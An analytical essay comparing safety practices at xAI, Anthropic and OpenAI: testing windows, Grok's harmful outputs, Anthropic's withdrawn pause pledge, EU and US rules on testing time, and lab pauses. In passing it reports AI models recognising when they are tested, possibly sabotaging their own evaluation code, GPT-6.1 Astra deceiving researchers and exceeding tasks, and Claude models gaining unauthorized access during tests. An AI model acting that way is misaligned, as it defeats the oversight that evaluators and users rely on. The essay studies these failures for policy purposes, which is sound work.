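According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk replied that separate safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". He is partly right, because a product engineer can often fix a fault faster than a separate team can argue for the fix. But if safety is everyone's job, nobody has hours set aside for it, and outsiders don't know whom to contact. Safety staff at X, for example, had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

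Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became a senior leader, sued the company in June 2026. Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who supervised him, rejected the safety measures he asked for and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

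Kim blames Ba and says Musk expected proper safety testing. Field's second source blames Musk, saying Musk wanted the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted a ruder chatbot but also wanted it tested for weapons risks. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety until he left in February 2026. xAI therefore had the same conflict of duties as Meta and OpenAI.

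### Launching in a permanent hurry

xAI announced its first model after a sprint of a day and a half. At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted staff that they would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. The company then had only a "somewhat fine-tuned base model" and a half-finished interface, according to Pohlen, a founding member quoted in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026). It announced Grok the following evening. Pohlen remembers this proudly as fast engineering. A check like the 24-hour one Anthropic later ran on Mythos Preview would have taken up two-thirds of the sprint.

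Work at xAI stayed rushed after the company had grown. Musk was constantly at its offices from May 2025, and managers advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer. Employees regularly worked nights and weekends. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. By 2026 he was reassigning engineers, setting up war rooms and running a huge group chat at all hours, according to a news report quoted in Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. One person described the result as a constant "fire drill".

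Posts claiming that xAI staff had pitched tents in the office were false, according to DigitEye's *Did xAI employees set up tents inside office*, which cites a denial by cofounder Greg Yang.

OpenAI's code red had a date and a stated goal, so staff could expect it to end. In Repenning's model of firefighting, a team needs quieter months to catch up on neglected work, and a constant fire drill leaves none. The reports don't say that managers moved people off safety work for launches, but the safety team had only two or three people to move.

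Field's sources also said that many release decisions were made in a company-wide chat that included Musk. They said engineers pushed changes straight to the live product, and for a long time no person reviewed them first. If this is accurate, there was often no testing period before release to shorten.

### Grok's failures in 2025

In February 2025, Grok stopped showing results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, saying the employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without asking anyone to confirm the change. His explanation also shows that one person could change a public chatbot's behaviour without a second person's approval.

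On 8 July, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok could post it (Fortune, 2025). xAI didn't explain the cause in these first statements. Screening posts before publication is an obvious precaution for a chatbot that writes on a social network, and it doesn't require a long series of expert tests.

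That month xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results, according to Fortune (2025). xAI published a model card more than a month after the release, according to The Verge Today.

OpenAI had taken even longer to publish GPT-4o's system card, so xAI wasn't unusually late compared with its rivals' worst cases. Hendrycks's statement and Kim's complaints can both be true, because a lab can test whether its model helps people build weapons and still neglect what the model says or draws for ordinary users. Kim became president of Hendrycks's organization in June 2026.

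### The images of January 2026

After xAI added Grok's image editing to X in December 2025, anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users asked it to "undress" real women and place them in sexual poses. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

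A team of three could not have checked these images by eye. Three people each viewing one image a second for eight hours a day would have got through about 950,000 in that time. xAI needed to block the requests before release, which takes engineering and a decision to forbid them.

xAI's leaders had months of notice. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, a post on X complaining about sexual image edits drew more than 27 million views. A person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, xAI had relaxed its rules. It had once told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output so that the chatbot wouldn't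 learn to make it, but by summer it let some of them label AI-made nude images.

More testing time would have added little, because people at both companies already knew about the fault. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report who decided to release the tools, or whether that person had read the warnings. But there were so many warnings that someone senior had probably heard about them.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. He said the company would immediately fix the bug if someone manipulated Grok into doing something unexpected. His denial was about naked images and the campaign group counted sexualized ones, so the denial doesn't directly contradict the count. But Grok complied with about nine in ten plain requests, so manipulation is a poor explanation for its behavior.

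xAI was slow to comment. A widely shared "apology" was text that Grok had generated at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. X later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal, and the Post found that users in the United States could still make them. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

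The company also had reasons not to hurry. Fortune (2026) noted that daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, and that xAI closed a $20 billion funding round during the scandal. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting more safety staff. It later laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It is unclear whether they included the people who maintained the new restrictions.

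### What xAI shows about bloat

xAI had few of the management layers that can delay or soften a warning. Its owner sat in the same group chat as its engineers, so a tester could in principle have reached him in one message. According to Field's second source, few would have tried: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Short lines of communication help only if employees can safely pass on bad news.

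The company did have one symptom of bloat, unclear ownership. X's safety staff didn't know whom to contact, and one former employee told Field that disagreements among leaders about which features to build sometimes stalled progress. Musk said rapid growth had forced xAI to restructure in February 2026 and part with some staff, according to TechBriefly's *xAI details product roadmap for Grok and Macrohard in public video* (2026).

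A lab can therefore have weak safety review without a crowd of managers or duplicated teams, so cutting staff and management layers won't fix the review by itself. Overstaffing may still have hurt Meta's Llama division, but xAI suffered from having too few people.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic described itself as a "large and growing organization", but gave no headcount. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that month, names the teams involved in the safety decision but doesn't give their sizes. Specialists in biology and hacking, along with a newly formed group called Takeoff Intel, tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticized the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed.

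This is a much fuller process than anyone has described at xAI, but it relied partly on weak evidence. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which would have required stronger precautions. The model had already scored above most of the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic had planned to use to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, there would have been a 5% chance of finding no one who disagreed if about 17% of the staff did.

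Anthropic is developing models too quickly to leave time for better tests. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one standard set of hacking challenges, so that set can no longer measure progress. Claude models also pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out what this means in practice. But Anthropic (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, states that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

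Outside testers had even less time. Apollo Research got an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, so Apollo had at most 13 days. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to design, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

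A longer testing window might have helped, but only if Apollo had found a test the model didn't recognize. Neither company says in the card whether Apollo asked for more time. Apollo's decision was useful because a weak pass could have reassured people who didn't read the details. Anthropic published Apollo's statement that its work provided no evidence for or against the model's alignment, and released the model.

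The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot for three working days on a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it. But the model could tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The institute warned that the model might behave differently when the stakes were real.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a long review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's releases were now only a month or two apart and that outside testers got "only days". He had earlier criticized OpenAI for the same thing. He thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 but that its process was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision on a later model.

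### Using Claude to debug its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that it used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". This software gives the model a task, records what it does and scores it. If a hacking test keeps stopping early, for example, an engineer may ask Claude to find the fault. A bad repair might shorten the time limit or count a successful attack as a failure, which would make the model look less capable than it is. A model with hidden goals could make such a change on purpose, and an engineer in a hurry might approve it.

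Anthropic thought the risk was low for Opus 4.6 because the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals and the company had found no sign of them. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the tests ran on software Claude had helped to repair. But the UK institute used its own tasks, and Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal workings. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, using some measurements of its own, but the model had already been on sale for weeks.

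Peter Wildeford, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's review, said one of his main concerns was Claude's role in its own evaluation. A more ordinary danger is that engineers stop understanding their own tests. Anthropic acknowledged this too, writing that if development stays this fast, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Automation saves hours, as it did for OpenAI's tests of o3, but someone needs time to check the automated work.

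### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic's safety procedures can't keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment also covered releasing those models.

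Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic can still pause, but the decision now depends on its leaders' judgment.

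The competitive argument for the change is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if a careful developer stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

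Anthropic's own announcement gave more space to other reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a finding by the research organization RAND that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Taken literally, the old promise might then have required a pause with no foreseeable end.

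The competitive argument is harder to limit, because every lab can use it. If five labs would each pause only when the other four did, all five would carry on, even if they all preferred a joint pause. Anthropic's history is also partial evidence against the argument. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so one lab's commitment had influenced its rivals. But stopping a training run is a much bigger sacrifice than writing a framework, so they might not have paused if Anthropic had.

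Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some said no lab's safety commitments could now be trusted. They have a point, since a commitment meant to hold under pressure is worth much less if the company drops it when pressure rises. Anthropic did meet the old policy's demands when it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, but it says these came at a reasonable cost.

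Anthropic answered that it was changing the policy openly and before its models reached the higher levels. It could have formally kept the promise and defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would go against the policy's purpose. That is a fair defence against the charge of concealment, but outsiders still lost a rule they could use to say that Anthropic ought to have stopped.

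The new policy took effect on the same day that Anthropic made Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, available for internal use. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but by then the question of when to stop was a practical one. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the first 29 months and then five between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one version.

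This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a lab's safety rule, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Competition affected what Anthropic had promised to do after a bad result, but there is no evidence that it shortened a test.

### The two labs on the five measures

| Measure | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | None published; former staff describe changes going straight to users | At most 13 days for Apollo and three working days for the UK institute on Opus 4.6 |
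| Staff and computing power for safety | Two or three people on the AI safety team for most of 2025; unknown in 2026 | At least four teams, sizes unpublished |
| Stop authority | Release decisions in a group chat that included Musk | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive; promise to pause withdrawn |
| Warnings | X's safety teams warned of illegal images, and xAI released the tools anyway | Anthropic published Apollo's caution and released the model |
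| Publication | Grok 4 card more than a month late | Opus 4.6 card by 6 February, sabotage report on 10 February |

Most of what outsiders know about xAI's practices comes from former employees, many of them anonymous and some with a grievance, and the company often did not reply. Nearly everything known about Anthropic's testing comes from Anthropic itself. These sources probably make xAI look worse than it is and Anthropic look better.

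Anthropic's openness also gives critics more to criticize. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 card, makes this point about its own findings. If xAI had hurriedly used Grok to repair its safety tests, outsiders would probably never have heard about it, so comparing labs by the number of faults they admit would favour those that disclose least.

The comparison is fairer on facts outsiders could see at both labs, such as when a safety report appeared and how the company responded to a public failure. Anthropic does better on these, although its models also broke into real systems during tests. Both labs were in a hurry, so pressure alone can't explain the difference. Staff numbers explain part of it, since two or three people can't produce a system card like Anthropic's. But xAI had billions of dollars and could have hired more. It chose instead to measure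 how long people talked to Grok, and it expanded its safety recruiting after the scandal.

Different priorities probably explain most of the gap between the two labs, but Anthropic was still susceptible to pressure. Its leaders had built several teams to find dangers and had promised in writing to stop if they couldn't contain them. Yet they gave outside testers only days to work, and they withdrew the promise when they thought rivals would not stop too.

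## Rules and practices meant to protect testing time

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. Legal duties are harder to drop. Some labs have also changed their own procedures to make tests easier to stop. So far, these measures have done more for publication and incident reporting than for testing time, and only the EU's guidance suggests a number of days for testing.

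### Twenty business days

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a lab to give its evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The lab must also give outside evaluators adequate time.

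The figure has little legal force. The code is voluntary, and because the 20 days are only an example, a signatory can argue that a shorter period suited a particular test. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Signatories use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a "presumption of conformity", but the law blog Technology's Legal Edge denies that they get any legal presumption. The disagreement matters little for testing time, because the code lets a lab justify a shorter period.

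The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest possible fine is $600 million. GPT-5.6 may have brought OpenAI about $670 million a month, so releasing such a model a month early could bring in enough to cover that fine, and an order to change the model is probably a stronger threat.

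Known external tests have been much shorter than 20 business days. METR had ten with Mythos 5.1, the UK AI Security Institute had three with Opus 4.6, and Apollo had at most ten with the same model. This doesn't prove that Anthropic violated the code, because the time a test needs depends on the risk and the method, and Anthropic's own staff also tested the models.

The code doesn't clearly specify which version of a model starts the testing period, so a lab could try to count from an early snapshot. Under a firmer rule, the period would start on the day testers receive the version intended for release and restart after any change large enough to alter the results.

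There is little evidence that 20 days is the right number. The study of drug approvals suggests that deadlines can make a review worse, but it can't show how long an AI evaluation should take.

### The cost of a fixed period

A minimum testing period for every update would delay a lot of harmless work. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, which would have needed 20 weeks of testing at 20 business days each. Users could also be stuck with a known fault for four weeks while the lab tested the fix.

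Managers can also treat a minimum testing period as a deadline. If evaluators ask for 40 days to resolve a worrying result, a manager can answer that they have already had the 20 days Europe recommends.

Scaling the testing period to the risk addresses much of this. Under the EU code, a lab can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and it can skip external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that don't raise the risk. It doesn't qualify if the lab knows of any other change, or foresees any new way for the model to cause harm, that would make it materially more dangerous.

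The sycophantic update to GPT-4o could probably have qualified for a lighter review for small updates, since none of OpenAI's tests measured flattery. Such a review is therefore reasonable for dangers a lab already measures, but it offers much less protection against new ones.

A lab could set its own minimum testing times in advance, such as three days for a minor update, 20 business days for a new model and 40 for a model close to a dangerous threshold, as o3 was. Someone outside the product team would have to decide which category applied, because the team would have an obvious reason to call its model a minor update.

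Even a long pre-release test would miss some harms. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that dependence on a chatbot builds up over months of use, and that companies under competitive pressure shorten adversarial testing and design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready. They want independent oversight like that in aviation, medicine and financial auditing. Their evidence is mainly reported harms rather than measured testing times, so it supports monitoring after release better than it supports any particular minimum testing period before release.

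### What the laws require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report before each new frontier model's release; send risk assessments to the state; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
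| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The law firms Goodwin (2025) and Mayer Brown, in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), describe the duties California imposes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes New York's requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

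These summaries of the three laws include no minimum testing time or number of safety staff. A lab could apparently test a model for three days and still comply if its own framework allowed it. If its published framework required longer testing, outsiders could at least see that the lab had broken its own rule.

The laws have already changed what labs publish. In May 2026, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

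The EU code gives a lab five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved, so a lab with poor monitoring has more time after a breach to report it. OpenAI learned of its models' probable role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. Under that rule, its report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began.

Illinois's annual audits could reveal problems that a single system card can't, such as testing windows that shrink with every release. But a lab that releases a model every month would make about twelve releases between audits, so the audits are unlikely to stop a rushed launch.

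Regulators may also be too busy to look closely. When the EU code came out, the chairs of the group that drafted its safety chapter urged the EU's AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of tracking the newest developments in AI.

### Who can say no

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff must now pause an activity that sets off a top-priority alert unless they can show that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that stopping the hacking test was unnecessary. OpenAI aims to send such alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so a dangerous test should stop within about an hour.

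False alarms could undermine the rule. If 19 of every 20 top-priority alerts are harmless, tired responders may start clearing them after a quick look, much as NASA's staff got used to damaged seals. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. That would prevent hasty dismissals, but it would also interrupt harmless work more often.

The 30-minute rule covers misbehaviour during training and testing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework gives management the final say on releasing a model.

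The EU code describes a more independent arrangement. Research or product executives remain responsible for the risks their work creates, but an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors them. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. A lab with this structure is presumed to have met the code's duty to assign clear responsibilities, though it can comply in other ways.

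Neither Meta's Wang nor OpenAI's Glaese could have been the independent executive, since Wang ran Meta's AI work and Glaese ran both research and safety. Another executive could have filled the role. The arrangement also addresses Brockman's argument for integrating safety with research, because the specialists can still work beside the people building the model as long as someone else checks their bosses.

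OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a safety objection can stop a release there. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

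OpenAI cancelled a valuable product before the public could use it, which is much stronger evidence than a written rule. But it had released GPT-6 Astra and two related models the same month, so it still had new products to sell. It had also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only ten weeks before the cancellation. A harder test would be cancelling a product when OpenAI had nothing else to release and a rival had just overtaken it.

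### Protecting staff, computing power and warnings

Under the EU code, a lab's management must monitor whether its safety work has enough people, money, information and computing power. The code requires resources "appropriate" to the risk but sets no figures, so a lab can formally comply while its specialists remain overworked.

A fixed ratio of monitoring machines to monitored machines would be harder to erode. At OpenAI's rate of about 20%, a lab with 1,000 monitored machines needs 200 more for monitoring, and a lab with 3,000 needs 600. A safety team of fixed size would fall further behind as the lab grew. But OpenAI's 20% is only an estimate of what monitoring currently requires, and the company hasn't promised to protect that share.

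OpenAI has protected some safety work by giving it priority. When it moved research into more secure computing environments in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. It also reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment, whereas emergencies usually pull staff away from such work. The reassigned staff would have needed training, as Brooks's law suggests, and the benefit would be short-lived if they returned to their old jobs once the emergency passed.

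Staff also need a safe way to report problems. California's law protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or public dangers from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It may be less help to people like the two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring, because they would have needed to connect that problem to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

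Protecting employees from punishment does not make executives act on their warnings. The EU code goes further by treating a lab's response to internal reports as a sign of its risk culture. It also suggests surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys would be useful at OpenAI, where three dismissed safety researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. A lab could also publish how many warnings it received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a delay.

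### When the labs slowed down

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training for models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped much of the research in which models could run code or reach the internet, and it restarted each project only once it met stricter security rules.

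The restrictions outlasted the two weeks. Glaese said in August that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that many projects involving GPT-6 Astra were still paused.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. At first only selected organizations could use the model, and OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited release can give testers more time without making every customer wait, but it doesn't help if the model is dangerous inside the lab.

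OpenAI used the August pause to improve its monitoring and security, but GPT-6.1 Astra still misbehaved in internal tests. The tougher standards seem to have been more useful in showing managers that the model wasn't ready.

In August, Anthropic said it didn't need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during badly configured tests. By November, a spokesperson was citing delays to the first stage of a recent model's training, which had given the company more time for security, but didn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

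A delay before training can prevent harm that a pre-release test would be too late to catch. But such a delay is very hard for outsiders to assess, because the company hasn't announced a launch date or given anyone a model to test.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several felt their leaders did not appreciate how serious the risks had become.

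With so many sources at two companies, a substantial number of employees are probably worried. But they are predicting what executives will do, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against that prediction. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Some people at the labs and in the wider research community want to keep the most powerful models for internal use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, however, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping models internal could also avoid protections tied to release. California's pre-release report is due when a lab offers a new model to others, and the EU code's full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. The code requires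 lighter tests during development, but the 20-day example applies to the full assessment.

### Agreements to slow down together

Most of these measures rely on a lab to resist competitive pressure. An agreement between rivals would reduce that pressure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two labs are about to release similar models. A month of extra testing is worth 3 points to the lab that does it. If one lab releases early while the other waits, the early one gains 10 points and the other loses 10.

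| | Other lab waits | Other lab rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | 3 | −7 |
| This lab rushes | 10 | 0 |

A lab scores 7 points more by rushing than by waiting, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore rush and score 0, although each would score 3 if both waited. A penalty of more than 7 points for rushing would make waiting the better choice in both cases. A contract or a law could impose this penalty, but someone would have to check that the labs were waiting.

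*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses agreements to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold, joint testing, and sharing news of incidents. An agreed pause would work badly if each lab relied only on its own tests, because a lab that tested less would find fewer reasons to stop. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

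By August 2026, the frontier labs had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped developing more powerful models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the industry to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune (2026).

Competition law makes it risky for labs in the United States to agree to delay launches. A joint delay can look like competitors restricting supply, and labs that compare launch dates may be sharing commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance in 2024.

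The risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

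The lawsuit doesn't establish an agreement, and executives can reach similar views without making a deal. The lawsuit could still make company lawyers more cautious about joint safety work. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could allow labs to share test methods and incident reports while forbidding them to discuss prices or launch dates.

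A legal minimum testing period would avoid much of this problem, because every lab selling in a country would have to wait, and rivals would not need to make a deal with each other. Labs that sold only elsewhere could still move faster, so competition between countries would remain.
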